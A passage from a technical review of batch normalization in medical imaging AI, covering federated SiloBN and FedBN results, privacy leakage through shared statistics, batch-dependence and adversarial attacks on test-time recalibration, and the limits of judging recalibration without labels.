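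Hou and Huang also measured how much the slide's own controls contributed by replacing them with regions from a different slide from the same scanner. Only 6.3% to 8.9% of SlideRuler's improvement depended on using the same slide, so nearly all of the correctable difference was common to every slide from that scanner. This favours the cohort version of the correction, which uses one set of values per scanner, over computing values for each patient. Hou and Huang acknowledge that the slide-specific part may also include biological differences.

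The study measured distances between features and did not test diagnoses. A correction could bring two scans of a tumour closer together by removing a feature that a classifier needs, and the study could not check for this because the slides had no clinical grades. Rescanning a finished slide also can't reproduce differences in staining. SlideRuler has an optional safety check that rejects a correction unless there is strong enough evidence that it helps. With this number of slides, the check rejected every correction, so all the results in the table come from running SlideRuler without it.

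Developers can also use paired scans to retrain the foundation model itself, once, before any hospital receives it. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) trained seven models to produce matching features for the same tissue under 50 combinations of scanner and stain. The average robustness index rose for every model, from 0.47 to 0.84 for Phikon-v2, although the researchers had used the same index to decide when to stop training. Most classification results also improved, but calibration got worse for several models.

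## Federated learning experiments that keep normalization at each hospital

Training on scans from many hospitals makes a network less dependent on any one scanner, but privacy rules often prevent hospitals from pooling their scans. Federated learning lets them train a network together without sharing their scans. In the basic procedure, called FedAvg, a central server sends the network to every hospital. Each hospital trains it for a few steps on its own labeled scans and sends the new weights back. The server averages the weights, usually giving more influence to hospitals with more scans, and sends out the result for the next round. If the network contains BN, FedAvg also averages the hospitals' BN means and variances.

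### Why averaged statistics can fit neither hospital

Suppose two hospitals each own one of the scanners from the earlier lesion example. At hospital A, a channel has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and a lesion gives a response of 14. At hospital B, the mean is 19, the standard deviation is 3, and a lesion gives 25. During training, each hospital normalizes with the statistics of its own batches. Average tissue gets 0 and a lesion gets 2 at both hospitals, and those values are used to train the shared weights.

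For prediction, the server averages the two means to 14.5 and the two variances to 6.5, which gives a standard deviation of 2.55. The normalized values become:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Value in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tissue | −1.77 | 1.77 | 0 |
| Lesion | −0.20 | 4.12 | 2 |

Averaging the normalization statistics across hospitals makes a lesion at hospital A look like average tissue and average tissue at hospital B look like a lesion. More training doesn't correct this, because the hospitals never use the averaged statistics while they train.

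### Two ways to keep normalization local

*Siloed Federated Learning for Multi-Centric Histopathology Datasets* (Andreux, Ogier du Terrail and colleagues, 2020) introduced SiloBN, in which each hospital keeps its own means and variances. *FedBN* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) kept the learned scale and shift local as well.

| | Means and variances | Scale and shift | All other weights |
|---|---|---|---|
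| FedAvg | Averaged | Averaged | Averaged |
| SiloBN | Local | Averaged | Averaged |
| FedBN | Local | Local | Averaged |

Separate normalization for each scanner predates these federated experiments. Karani, Chaitanya and colleagues (2018), in *A Lifelong Learning Approach to Brain MR Segmentation Across Scanners and Protocols*, gave a brain MRI network separate BN layers for each scanner or protocol. Fitting new layers with four labeled images raised the Dice score from 46% to 84% on one new dataset and from 29% to 72% on another.

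SiloBN and FedBN can behave differently when hospitals have different shares of sick patients. Take the channel from the prevalence example, where healthy patients average 0 and diseased patients 4, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A raw threshold of 2 separates the groups well. Suppose 80% of patients have the disease at a referral hospital and 5% have it at a screening clinic with the same scanner. After each site normalizes with its own statistics, the raw value of 2 becomes −0.64 at the hospital and 1.36 at the clinic. With SiloBN, both sites use the same later layers, which can't apply the right threshold to this channel at both sites. A threshold halfway between the two normalized values would miss 45% of diseased patients at the hospital and flag 25% of healthy people at the clinic.

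FedBN can avoid this error. Each site learns its own scale and shift from labeled scans, so training can move both thresholds back to 2. A site without labels cannot learn its own scale and shift.

*Overcoming the Challenges of Batch Normalization in Federated Learning* (2024) shows that, for a one-layer network and Gaussian data at each site, normalizing with only local statistics makes the data harder to separate. It proposes normalizing consistently across sites during training and estimating the statistics of the combined data for prediction. On CIFAR-10 photographs, this method performed as well as training on pooled data.

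### The first results

Andreux and colleagues tested SiloBN on lymph-node patches from the five Camelyon17 hospitals and, separately, from the two Camelyon16 hospitals. They compared it with training on the pooled slides, training at each hospital alone, and FedAvg. They also repeated the tests with BN removed from the network. The table gives the average AUC across hospitals, with ten training steps between exchanges for the federated methods.

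| Training | Camelyon16, BN | Camelyon17, BN | Camelyon16, no BN | Camelyon17, no BN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled slides | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Each hospital alone | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| FedAvg | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| SiloBN | 0.94 | 0.88 | – | – |

SiloBN did as well as pooled training with the same network, while averaging the BN statistics made the network worse on Camelyon16 than training at one hospital alone. Keeping the statistics local therefore avoided the damage from averaging, but FedAvg without BN also avoided it and did almost as well as SiloBN. Andreux and colleagues point out that their network was shallower than usual and worked better without BN, which they call not entirely realistic. FedProx, which penalizes each hospital for moving its weights far from the shared ones, scored 0.87 and 0.81 without BN.

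The medical evidence for FedBN was weaker. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish people with autism from controls using functional MRI, which records brain activity, from 370 people at four institutions. Average accuracy was 68.7% with FedBN, 67.8% with both FedAvg and FedProx, and about 63% when each institution trained alone. FedBN came first at three institutions but scored 2.1 points below FedAvg at the fourth. The network's input was a list of 5,995 connection strengths between brain regions, so this test shows little about how FedBN handles differences in scanned images. The gain was larger on photographs of office objects from four sources, where average accuracy was 62.7% with FedAvg and 70.5% with FedBN.

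Li and colleagues also prove that FedBN trains faster than FedAvg in a simplified two-layer network. The guaranteed speed depends on the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that compares every pair of training examples. FedBN sets the entries for pairs from different hospitals to zero, which can't lower that eigenvalue. The proof assumes that the differences between hospitals are unrelated to the labels, so it doesn't cover hospitals with different shares of sick patients. It also concerns how quickly the training error falls, which is weak evidence about accuracy on new patients.

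### A benchmark with nine tasks

*FL-MedSegBench* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 federated methods on nine segmentation tasks, using scans from 27 datasets. The table gives the average Dice score across the sites in each task.

| Task | Sites | Each site alone | FedAvg | SiloBN | FedBN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, tissue slides | 3 | 71.5% | 66.8% | 73.9% | 74.4% |
| Polyps, endoscopy | 5 | 75.6% | 74.4% | 78.1% | 78.3% |
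| Vessels, retinal photographs | 6 | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.1% | 75.7% |
| Eyelid glands, infrared | 2 | 76.1% | 74.3% | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| Right ventricle, MRI | 5 | 79.0% | 82.4% | 82.5% | 83.1% |
| Brain tumour, MRI | 9 | 82.8% | 85.6% | 84.8% | 85.6% |
| Pancreas, MRI | 5 | 47.5% | 61.0% | 61.8% | 61.0% |
| Breast tumour, ultrasound | 4 | 80.6% | 80.6% | 80.2% | 80.4% |
| Prostate, MRI | 6 | 79.4% | 84.1% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

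Zhu and colleagues compared 13 methods on nine tasks. On average, FedBN beat FedAvg clearly on slides, polyps and retinal vessels, and by less than a point on the right ventricle and eyelid glands. The two were level on brain tumours and the pancreas, and FedAvg was slightly ahead on ultrasound and the prostate. FedBN had the highest average of all the methods in three tasks, and SiloBN scored below FedAvg in four. These averages support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that methods with local BN consistently outperform those that train one shared model.

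The biggest gain came from the tissue slides, where each "site" was a different scanner and all the images showed the same type of breast cancer. This is close to a pure scanner shift, which local statistics should correct best. But each scanner supplied only 60 images, and FedAvg's score for one scanner had a standard deviation of 9.4 points between runs. FedRDN, which randomly alters each site's training images using image statistics from the other sites, reached 75.0% on the same slides while sharing its BN layers. As with the colour changes in the earlier slide experiments, more variety in training helped about as much as separate statistics.

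FedAvg's half-point lead on the prostate data is also uncertain. Two of the six sites had 12 patients each, and another had 13. Only a fifth of the patients at these sites were used for testing, so each site's score is based on two or three people.

Local BN's performance also depended on how often the sites exchanged weights. On polyps, FedBN's score fell from 80.8% with 400 rounds of exchange to 76.2% with 50, although the total amount of training was the same. With fewer rounds, each site trains longer on its own between exchanges, and its weights can drift further from the others'.

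### A hospital that never trained

A hospital that adopts the network after training has no local normalization layers. With SiloBN, it receives all the weights and only has to compute the means and variances, which it can do from unlabeled scans. This is ordinary recalibration, for which Andreux and colleagues recommend AdaBN. With FedBN, the hospital also needs scale and shift parameters. Li and colleagues suggest averaging those of the training hospitals, although no hospital trained with that average.

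Andreux and colleagues tested SiloBN by training on Camelyon16 and recalibrating on Camelyon17. SiloBN had a higher average AUC than a FedAvg network without BN, which scored 0.92, and varied less between hospitals and training runs. One weakness of the test is that only three of the five Camelyon17 hospitals were new to the network. Another is that the two networks differed in design as well as statistics, so the comparison doesn't show how much recalibration itself contributed. The mix of patches was also favourable, since tumour made up similar shares of the training patches (36%) and the Camelyon17 test patches (45%).

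Li and colleagues tested FedBN's version only on distorted handwritten digits. Its accuracy was about one percentage point higher than FedAvg's and almost the same as FedProx's.

The best medical test of borrowed normalization layers gave a discouraging result. Wagner, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a network to outline brain lesions on MRI from five databases and tested it on two others in *Feasibility of Federated Learning from Client Databases with Different Brain Diseases*. They compared local BN with averaged BN, instance normalization, group normalization (which normalizes groups of channels within each image) and a network that rescales its filters instead of its responses. The table gives Dice scores.

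| Normalization | Five training databases | New stroke database | New tumour database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local BN | 69.1% | 49.9% | 70.1% |
| Averaged BN | 62.9% | 54.5% | 68.0% |
| Instance normalization | 66.0% | 55.3% | 72.7% |
| Group normalization | 66.1% | – | – |
| Rescaled filters | 66.8% | 52.8% | 72.1% |

Local BN scored best at the training hospitals but had the lowest average on the new databases, so a developer who chose a method by those training-hospital scores would have picked the wrong one for other hospitals. Local BN was the only method tested on the new databases that used unlabeled scans from them, yet instance normalization beat it there by 5.4 points on stroke and 2.6 on tumours.

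Recalibration may not explain all of this. Each training database covered a different disease, so the scale and shift learned from it probably adapted to that disease as well as to the scanner, and an average over five diseases may suit none of them. Testing the borrowed scale and shift with other statistics would have separated the two explanations, but Wagner and colleagues didn't do this. The new databases also had combinations of MRI sequences that the network hadn't trained on.

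For the results above, Wagner and colleagues randomly left out sequences during training so that the network learned to cope without them. When they skipped this step, averaged BN scored 0% on the new tumour database and recalibrated local BN scored 36.8%. Recomputing the statistics improved the score, but preparing the network for missing sequences during training helped far more.

FedBN did better in tests on retinal photographs. *FedDAG* (2025) trained models on five of six collections and tested them on the sixth, holding out each collection in turn. FedBN had a higher AUC than FedAvg on every held-out collection, averaging 72.6% against 70.2%. However, FedProx, which doesn't keep BN local, averaged 73.1%. FedBN and FedAvg had nearly the same average F1 score, at 48.5% and 48.4%.

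Zhu and colleagues also tested on five unseen datasets but left out both FedBN and SiloBN, so their benchmark can't show which kind of BN a new hospital should use.

A new hospital may also have an unusual share of sick patients, which would distort its recomputed statistics. *pFedBBN* (2025) is designed for such sites. Each site adapts on unlabeled data using statistics that balance the classes, and the server combines each site's model with those of sites that have similar data. Without labels, the balancing depends on the network's own predictions, as it did for blood cells.

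### What shared statistics reveal

Both original papers suggest that keeping BN statistics local protects privacy, though neither tested it. If a hospital trains on a single image and shares its statistics, the server can learn about that image. Software commonly moves the running mean a tenth of the way toward each new batch's mean, so if the hospital's mean for a channel goes from 10 to 10.4, the server can work out that the image's mean for that channel was 14. Repeating this for every channel in every BN layer gives the server a detailed description of one patient's scan.

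Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?*, built an attack that tries to reconstruct training images from the weight changes and BN statistics a hospital sends. It starts from an average chest X-ray and adjusts it until it would produce the same weight changes and statistics. They simulated nine hospitals, each with between 1 and 512 training images. From the hospital with one image, the attack recovered a picture close enough to identify the original among all the images in the study. For the other hospitals, which had at least eight images each, the reconstructions resembled the real X-rays less than the starting picture did. At these hospitals, the statistics mix many images, and the attacker can only estimate how the statistics changed from batch to batch.

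Some of the reconstructions' apparent success also comes from the starting image. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) notes that these medical reconstructions rely heavily on prior knowledge of anatomy. Chest X-rays look broadly alike, so a convincing ribcage may not have come from the patient's own X-ray.

Withholding the statistics makes an attack harder. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021) found that reconstructions of ordinary photographs got worse when the attacker didn't know the exact BN statistics of the batch. SiloBN and FedBN both hide them, but the hospitals still send their other weights, which also carry information. Hatamizadeh and colleagues also blocked their attack by adding random noise to everything a hospital sends, but this lowered accuracy.

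Statistics from thousands of scans are unlikely to expose a single patient, but they may still reveal information about the hospital. A channel's mean depends on prevalence, so whoever runs the server could estimate the hospital's disease rate if they knew how the channel responds to healthy and diseased patients. A hospital that only recalibrates a finished network avoids these risks because it can compute the statistics itself without sharing them.

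### What simulated federations leave out

In all of these studies, researchers divided existing collections of scans among simulated hospitals. Some of the divisions are quite artificial. Fiszer, Ciupek and Malawski (2025), in *Validation of Various Normalization Methods for Brain Tumor Segmentation*, split the scans of 493 people from a single scanner into six equal groups. They left one group unchanged and standardized the brightness of each of the other five in a different way. FedBN reached a Dice score of 91.6%, FedAvg 90.6% and training on the pooled scans 91.9%.

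Those six "hospitals" differed only in brightness, which is about the easiest difference to correct. Real hospitals also differ in their patients, their image resolution and how their doctors draw outlines. Fiszer and colleagues had also replaced BN with group normalization because BN gave worse results, so their version of FedBN kept only the scale and shift at each site and didn't test local BN statistics.

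Collections from real hospitals solve some of these problems, but one collection can include images from several scanners. One of the six sites in Zhu and colleagues' retinal vessel task used three cameras, so its local statistics have the same drawback as those from a batch that mixes two scanners. Hospitals also replace their machines over the years and would need new statistics each time.

Researchers also control the mix of cases. For example, Andreux and colleagues limited the number of healthy patches from each slide so that tumour patches wouldn't be too rare. A clinic would need labels to do this for new patients.

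Finally, these experiments often leave out small hospitals. For the brain tumour task, Zhu and colleagues kept only the nine largest of 33 institutions because the others had too few patients. The excluded hospitals would have the noisiest local statistics, and their patients would be the easiest to expose.

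## Perturbation tests: how one patient's scan changes another's result

A hospital that recalibrates on its own keeps its statistics separate from other hospitals', but its patients may still share statistics with one another. With per-batch recalibration, the result for scan $x_i$ depends on all $n$ scans in the batch:

$$\hat y_i=f\bigl(x_i;\ \mu(x_1,\dots,x_n),\ \sigma(x_1,\dots,x_n)\bigr)$$

Perturbation tests measure this dependence. Researchers leave one image untouched, change its companions and check whether the network's answer for the untouched image changes.

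### One artefact in a batch of four

Suppose four patients' scans have channel means of 9, 10, 11 and 10, each with a within-scan standard deviation of 2. The batch mean is 10. The batch variance is 4 from within the scans plus 0.5 from the differences between their means, or 4.5 in total, so the standard deviation is 2.12. A voxel in the second scan with a response of 14 gets a normalized value of (14 − 10)/2.12 = 1.9.

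If the fourth scan is replaced with one that has an artefact, for example from a metal implant, and a mean of 30, the batch mean rises to 15 and the standard deviation to 8.9. The same voxel in the same patient then gets (14 − 15)/8.9 = −0.1. A network that had learned to treat 1.9 as a lesion would probably miss the lesion here.

The artefact distorts the result more through the variance than through the mean. If one scan in a batch of $n$ lies a distance $D$ from the average of the others, it moves the mean by $D/n$ and raises the variance by $D^2(n-1)/n^2$. With 100 scans instead of four, the same artefact moves the mean by only 0.2 but nearly doubles the variance, from 4.5 to 8.5. The voxel's value then falls to 1.3. Later layers can dampen or amplify the change.

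### Rerunning a scan and the order of arrival

If a clinic reruns a patient's scan in a batch with different scans, the result can change even though the scan and the network are the same. Some genetic tests have the same problem. *A surprisingly tricky issue when using genomic signatures for personalized medicine* (Leek, 2015) describes tests that subtract each gene's average over a group of patients before making a prediction. *Ten quick tips for ensuring machine learning model validity* (Goh, Kabir and colleagues, 2024) calls this dependence on other samples test set bias, and warns that any normalization across samples can cause it.

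Kostka and Spang (2008) give an example from breast cancer in *Microarray Based Diagnosis Profits from Better Documentation of Gene Expression Signatures*. A test predicted that one patient would stay free of relapse when they normalized the patient's data with the rest of a study, but predicted a relapse when they normalized the same data separately. Across eight studies of various cancers, changing the normalization in this way changed a median of 18% of diagnoses, and 30% in the worst case. The samples came from the same studies throughout, so differences between laboratories can't explain the changes.

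Arrival order matters because it determines which scans share a batch. Jhawar and Wang compared five options on non-medical images, including the source-only model, per-batch recalibration and Tent. They presented the same images once in random order and once with related images kept together. The best option changed in 157 of 270 comparisons on CIFAR-100-C and in 33 of 36 on DomainNet, a collection of photographs and drawings. On DomainNet, the source-only model's predictions were the same in both orders, and the grouped order strongly favoured that model over adaptation.

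*Few-Shot Adaptation of Pre-Trained Networks for Domain Shift* (2022) reports a more extreme case on another collection of everyday images. Per-batch recalibration averaged more than 80% accuracy when the images were shuffled, but test-time adaptation fell to about 37% when they were sorted by class. A hospital groups its scans in a similar way when it schedules all its cancer follow-ups for the same morning.

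### Audits and shared errors

To reproduce a patient's result, an auditor needs every scan in the batch. If the model uses a running average of the statistics, the auditor also needs every earlier batch in its original order. If the hospital deletes one of those scans, nobody can recompute the other patients' results from the remaining images alone.

Saving the statistics with each result would solve most of this problem. A ResNet-50 uses 53,120 means and variances, which take up about 0.2 megabytes. With these and the patient's scan, an auditor could repeat the prediction without seeing anyone else's images. Kostka and Spang recommend the same approach for genetic tests. When they applied stored normalization values to new patients, the median share of changed diagnoses fell from 18% to 1%. But an auditor couldn't tell from the saved statistics why a value was unusual, so investigating an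 error would still require the companion scans.

Explanation maps need the same record. Bahumanya and colleagues found that recalibration substantially changed the maps of convolutional networks, although they didn't vary the other images in the batch. A map that an auditor later makes with different statistics may therefore highlight different tissue from the one the pathologist saw.

Shared statistics also make errors occur together, because one artefact can spoil the results of several patients on the same day. A validation study that counts these patients as independent will underestimate the uncertainty in its error rate. Suppose a study tests 200 patients in batches of 20, and the errors of two patients in the same batch have a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the study gives about as much information about the error rate as 69 independent patients.

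A stable overall score doesn't rule out such changes. In *Individual predictions matter* (2019), researchers trained 50 networks on the same chest X-rays and varied only the order of the training images. The AUC on more than 20,000 test images changed little, but predictions for individual X-rays varied widely. That variation came from training rather than from the other scans in a batch at prediction time, but a steady AUC could also hide individual changes caused by per-batch recalibration.

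### Experiments with manipulated companions

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, asked how much harm an attacker could do by controlling part of a batch. In batches of 200 corrupted photographs, they altered a few to cause wrong predictions for the others. If the network had used stored statistics, the altered images couldn't have affected predictions for the others.

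In one test, researchers altered some images to make the network give a chosen wrong label to another, untouched image. On ImageNet-C, this worked in 81% of trials with five altered images and in 99% with ten. On CIFAR-10-C, it worked in 26% of trials with ten altered images and in 93% with 40. Tent was almost as vulnerable as recalibration on ImageNet-C, so its extra training offered little protection.

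In another test, some images in each batch were altered to cause as many errors as possible on the untouched ones. Altering a tenth of each ImageNet-C batch raised the error rate on the rest from 48% to 79%. On CIFAR-10-C, altering a fifth of each batch raised it from 11% to 28%.

Both people and routine accuracy checks might miss such an attack. Altered images that looked almost the same as the originals also worked, but the attack needed more of them. In a variant designed to avoid detection, Wu and colleagues changed the targeted prediction in more than 75% of trials, while accuracy on the other untouched images fell by only about two percentage points.

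These are worst cases, because the attacker knew the network and could see every image in the batch. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) tested attackers who could not see other users' images and found that they had much more difficulty harming those users' results, especially when the adaptation method averaged the network's weights over time. A hospital's accidental artefacts are also likely to do less damage than images designed to cause errors, although an artefact can change an image much more than an attacker's subtle alteration does.

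Neither attack study used medical images, so we can't tell from them how often an implant or a blurred scan would change another patient's diagnosis. The closest medical evidence comes from the fatty-liver experiments, which changed the mix of patients without corrupting any scan. A hospital could measure the effect directly by running one scan in many random batches of other scans and recording how much its output varies. This test needs no labels, but it can't show whether the output is correct.

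### Medians instead of means

A single extreme value can move a mean any distance, but a median stays within the range of the normal values as long as they form the majority. *MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) therefore subtracts the channel's median and divides by the square root of the average squared distance from it.

They tested this on more heavily corrupted photographs, again in batches of 200. The table gives the error on untouched images when the attack was designed to cause as many errors as possible.

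| Photographs | Share altered | Mean, no attack | Mean, attack | Median, no attack | Median, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 20% | 14.9% | 31.0% | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 20% | 40.1% | 59.8% | 40.8% | 48.6% |
| ImageNet-C | 10% | 66.6% | 81.5% | 69.6% | 69.7% |

The median prevented nearly all of the damage on ImageNet-C and about half of it on the other two collections. It also raised the error by 0.3 to 2.9 percentage points when there was no attack. On ImageNet-C, it reduced the success rate of attacks on one chosen image from 98% to 0.4%.

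Removing images on which the network was uncertain gave little protection, because the network tended to be confident about the altered images. Altered images made up 20% of a batch before filtering and at least 15% afterwards.

Park and colleagues also tested a segmentation network trained on street photographs and applied to computer-generated scenes. Each batch had three images, one of them altered. The mean overlap with the true outlines fell from 25.4% to 17.1% with ordinary recalibration, and from 24.2% to 21.6% with median-based recalibration. Many medical networks use batches of similar size, but this network performed poorly even before the attack.

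In the four-scan example, the median rises only from 10 to 10.9 when the artefact appears. The voxel's normalized value still falls from 1.9 to 0.3, because the method averages the squared distances and the artefact makes that average very large. Using a median for the spread as well gave stronger protection against attacks on a chosen image, but it raised the error on ImageNet-C without an attack from 66.6% to 85.1%. Part of this increase may come from a difference in scale, because the median distance from the centre of a bell curve is only about two thirds of the standard deviation and the published formula doesn't correct for this.

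Another difficulty with medical images is that if 70% of a scan is air, the median over all positions is the response to air, regardless of how the tissue looks. Taking the median of the patients' means instead would avoid this. In the example, that median would be 10.5 with the artefact included. Neither kind of median corrects for a change in disease prevalence.

### What each remedy gives up

The table applies several remedies to the voxel from the worked example. The running average keeps 80% of its previous value with each batch.

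| Statistics | Voxel, normal fourth scan | Voxel, artefact in fourth scan | Main disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the batch | 1.9 | −0.1 | Results depend on companions |
| Median of the batch | 1.9 | 0.3 | Higher error without artefacts |
| Running average | 1.9 | 0.7 | Artefacts affect later patients |
| Buffer of 100 patients | 1.9 | 1.3 | Slow to follow changes in equipment |
| Patient's own scan | 2.0 | 2.0 | Anatomy and disease affect the statistics |
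| Frozen site cohort | 1.9 | 1.9 | Doesn't follow changes in equipment |

Computing statistics separately for each patient prevents one patient's scan from changing another's result, which Zhang and colleagues name as a practical advantage of their method for multiple sclerosis. The patient with the implant may still get a poor result, but nobody else is affected. Wu and colleagues note that methods using a single image usually perform worse than those using a batch. Performance also depends on how the network was trained. In *A novel deep learning based hippocampus subfield segmentation method*, the network was trained on one case at a time, and each new case's own statistics worked much better than the stored ones.

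A running average reduces the immediate effect of an artefact but prolongs it. After ten further batches of normal scans, the voxel's value in the example would still be 1.6 instead of 1.9. Park and colleagues found that a running average reduced the success of attacks on a chosen ImageNet-C image from 98% to 11%. It protected less well when every batch contained altered images. The error on untouched CIFAR-10-C images was then 28.8%, compared with 21.7% when the attack affected a single batch.

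A large buffer of recent scans spreads the influence over more patients, but it needs a cap on each patient's weight so that someone with hundreds of slices can't dominate it. A 1% cap requires at least 100 patients, and the table shows that one extreme scan can still matter at that size. With 1,000 equally weighted patients, the voxel's value would be 1.8. Recomputing the statistics exactly also requires the scans themselves, because the software has to recalibrate the layers in order.

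Blending the stored statistics with the batch statistics limits the damage without a buffer. Wu and colleagues gave the stored values a weight of 60% and used only stored values in the last few BN layers, where altered images had distorted the statistics most. On ImageNet-C, this roughly halved the attack's success rate with little loss of accuracy. Predictions still depended partly on the batch, and more altered images could overcome the defence.

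With a frozen site cohort, as in AdaBN, a patient's result doesn't depend on the other patients in the batch, and the statistics don't have to be estimated from one patient. Genetic testing adopted a similar solution. *Computational Models for Transplant Biomarker Discovery* explains that methods that normalize many samples together don't suit clinical samples, which usually arrive singly or in small groups. McCall and Irizarry (2011), in *Thawing Frozen Robust Multi-array Analysis (fRMA)*, describe software that takes its normalization values from a large reference collection and processes each new sample separately. Assembling the collection took so much work that the method was at first available only for the most widely used equipment. Their software lets users create frozen values from their own data.

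Freezing the statistics lowers accuracy only slightly if conditions stay the same, as Nado and colleagues found when they reused the values from one batch of 500 photographs. Each time the hospital recomputes the statistics for a new scanner or protocol, it should save the old values and the dates they were in use.

A bad scan in the cohort would affect every later patient, so the hospital needs to check the cohort before using it. The hospital could leave out each patient in turn, recompute the statistics and see how much the results change on a fixed set of scans. If the artefact were in a cohort of 100, leaving out that patient would move the voxel's value from 1.3 back to 1.9, while leaving out any other patient would hardly change it.

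## Tests of ways to check recalibration without labels

Leaving out one patient at a time shows how stable the results are, but not whether they are correct. Suppose a hospital runs 1,000 unlabeled scans through the source-only model and the recalibrated one, the two give different answers on 80, and the hospital needs to know which model is right more often. Researchers have proposed many ways to estimate this without labels, but all of them assume something about how the new scans differ from the training scans, and the unlabeled scans alone can't confirm that assumption.

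### Identical scans with different diagnoses

In the prevalence example, the source-only model has a threshold of 2, and diseased patients on the original scanner give the same responses as healthy patients on a scanner that adds 4. The two models would get these shares of each group right:

| Patients at the new site | Source-only model correct | Recalibrated model correct |
|---|---|---|
| All diseased, same scanner | 97.7% | 50% |
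| All healthy, scanner adds 4 | 2.3% | 50% |

The source-only model is far better in one case and far worse in the other. The responses have the same distribution in both cases, so any calculation based only on them leads to the same choice of model, which is wrong in one case.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even someone who knew exactly how images and diagnoses were related in the training population, and had unlimited unlabeled scans from the new site, could work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if further assumptions fixed the probability of disease for every new image. Those probabilities would also be enough to make the best possible diagnosis, so estimating accuracy is, in general, as hard as finding the best classifier.

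### What a hospital would have to assume

One common assumption, called covariate shift, is that the mix of images changes between sites but any given image still has the same probability of disease. The hospital can then estimate the model's error at the new site from labeled training-site scans, giving more weight to the kinds of scan that are more common at the new site. This also requires every kind of image at the new site to occur in the training population, but a new scanner can easily produce images that don't.

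If the hospital assumes that only disease prevalence has changed, recalibration has no scanner effect to correct, and the hospital can estimate the new prevalence and use it to reweight the known error rates for healthy and diseased patients. If it assumes that the patients are comparable and that the shift is a simple change of scale and offset, recalibration is the right choice.

Garg and colleagues show that no single method can give correct estimates under both covariate shift and prevalence shift, because the same scans can be consistent with different error rates. A hospital therefore needs information from outside the images. For example, if it replaced a scanner in March and its referrals didn't change, a sudden change in the scans that month probably came from the new scanner.

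### Why confidence can rise without accuracy

The simplest check is to prefer the model with more confident predictions, or equivalently lower entropy. But recalibration can raise confidence even when the images contain no useful information. Suppose a new protocol hides the disease completely, so that the responses in the example are only noise around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Because the stored standard deviation is 2.24, the source-only model places patients an average of only 0.18 from the threshold after normalization, and its confidence is appropriately low.

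Recalibration divides by 0.5 instead, which raises the average distance to 0.80, close to the 0.90 seen in training. The model now looks almost as confident as it did at the training hospital, but half its answers are still wrong. Target statistics give each channel its usual mean and spread, whether the spread comes from disease or noise.

Confidence can also stay almost the same when accuracy improves, as it did in Eastwood and colleagues' test on tissue slides.

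Dong and colleagues tested entropy as a way to choose between statistics for segmentation. For each image, they kept whichever of their six blended predictions had the lowest entropy. The average Dice score was 69.4%, compared with 71.2% for the best fixed blend, which can only be identified with labels. Choosing by entropy still beat using only the stored statistics or only the image's own. But for networks trained on the RITE collection of retinal photographs, choosing by entropy scored 56.3%, compared with 55.9% for the source-only model, and did worse than all five other options.

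Most pixels in a medical image are background, so a segmentation network that predicts the background confidently can have low average entropy even if its predictions for the organ are uncertain. Dong and colleagues therefore also calculated entropy separately for the predicted organ and the background, then averaged the two values.

After further training, a model's confidence may no longer reflect its accuracy at all. *AETTA* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2024) followed Tent on a sequence of photographs whose type of corruption kept changing. As Tent's accuracy fell, its confidence rose, and it assigned more and more images to a few classes. Recalibration without further training avoids this failure, but not the one in the noise example.

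### Thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues use confidence less directly, by counting the scans that exceed a confidence threshold. If a network is right on 90% of labeled scans from the training hospital, the developer sets the threshold at the confidence level that 90% of those scans exceed. If 84% of scans at a new site exceed the same threshold, the estimated accuracy there is 84%. The network's stated probabilities don't have to be accurate, but the share of scans above the threshold must still match the share the network gets right at the new site.

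On natural variants of ImageNet, these estimates differed from the true accuracy by an average of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. On corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, the errors were 3.9 and 11.9 points, respectively. The method did worse when the classes contained new subgroups, such as unfamiliar kinds of animal. In one test the average error rose from 4.2 to 11.4 points, and in another from 10.3 to 18.3. A hospital whose patients have a different subtype of a disease could face a similar problem.

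Garg and colleagues also studied a simple model with one feature that reliably identifies the class and another that is only sometimes correlated with it. The estimate was exact when only the correlation changed, but too high when the reliable feature lost its strongest values. In a hospital, milder disease or poorer image contrast could cause that loss.

They tested fixed networks. With a recalibrated network, the developer also has to decide which statistics to use when setting the threshold. Running the training-site scans with the new site's statistics would normalize them wrongly, so the developer could end up setting the threshold for a network that performs much worse than it does at the new site. Running each site's scans with its own statistics avoids this, but assumes that the relationship between confidence and accuracy is the same at both sites.

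### Confidence adjusted for each class

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent medical test of confidence-based estimates. Its method, MOVAL, uses labeled scans from the training site to correct the confidence separately for each class. In a segmentation task, a single correction for all classes would mostly fit the background. MOVAL then averages several confidence-based estimates.

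For segmentation, it estimates the Dice score from the corrected probabilities $\hat p_i$. If $F$ is the set of pixels that the network marks as organ or lesion, the estimate is

$$\hat D=\frac{2\sum_{i\in F}\hat p_i}{|F|+\sum_i \hat p_i}$$

The second sum in the denominator includes all pixels and represents the expected size of the true structure, so a lesion whose pixels all have probabilities near zero adds almost nothing to it. Suppose a network marks 100 pixels with an average probability of 90% and gives every other pixel a probability near zero. The estimated Dice score is 180/190, or 95%. If 90 of the marked pixels are correct but the network has missed a second lesion of 90 pixels, the true score is 180/280, or 64%.

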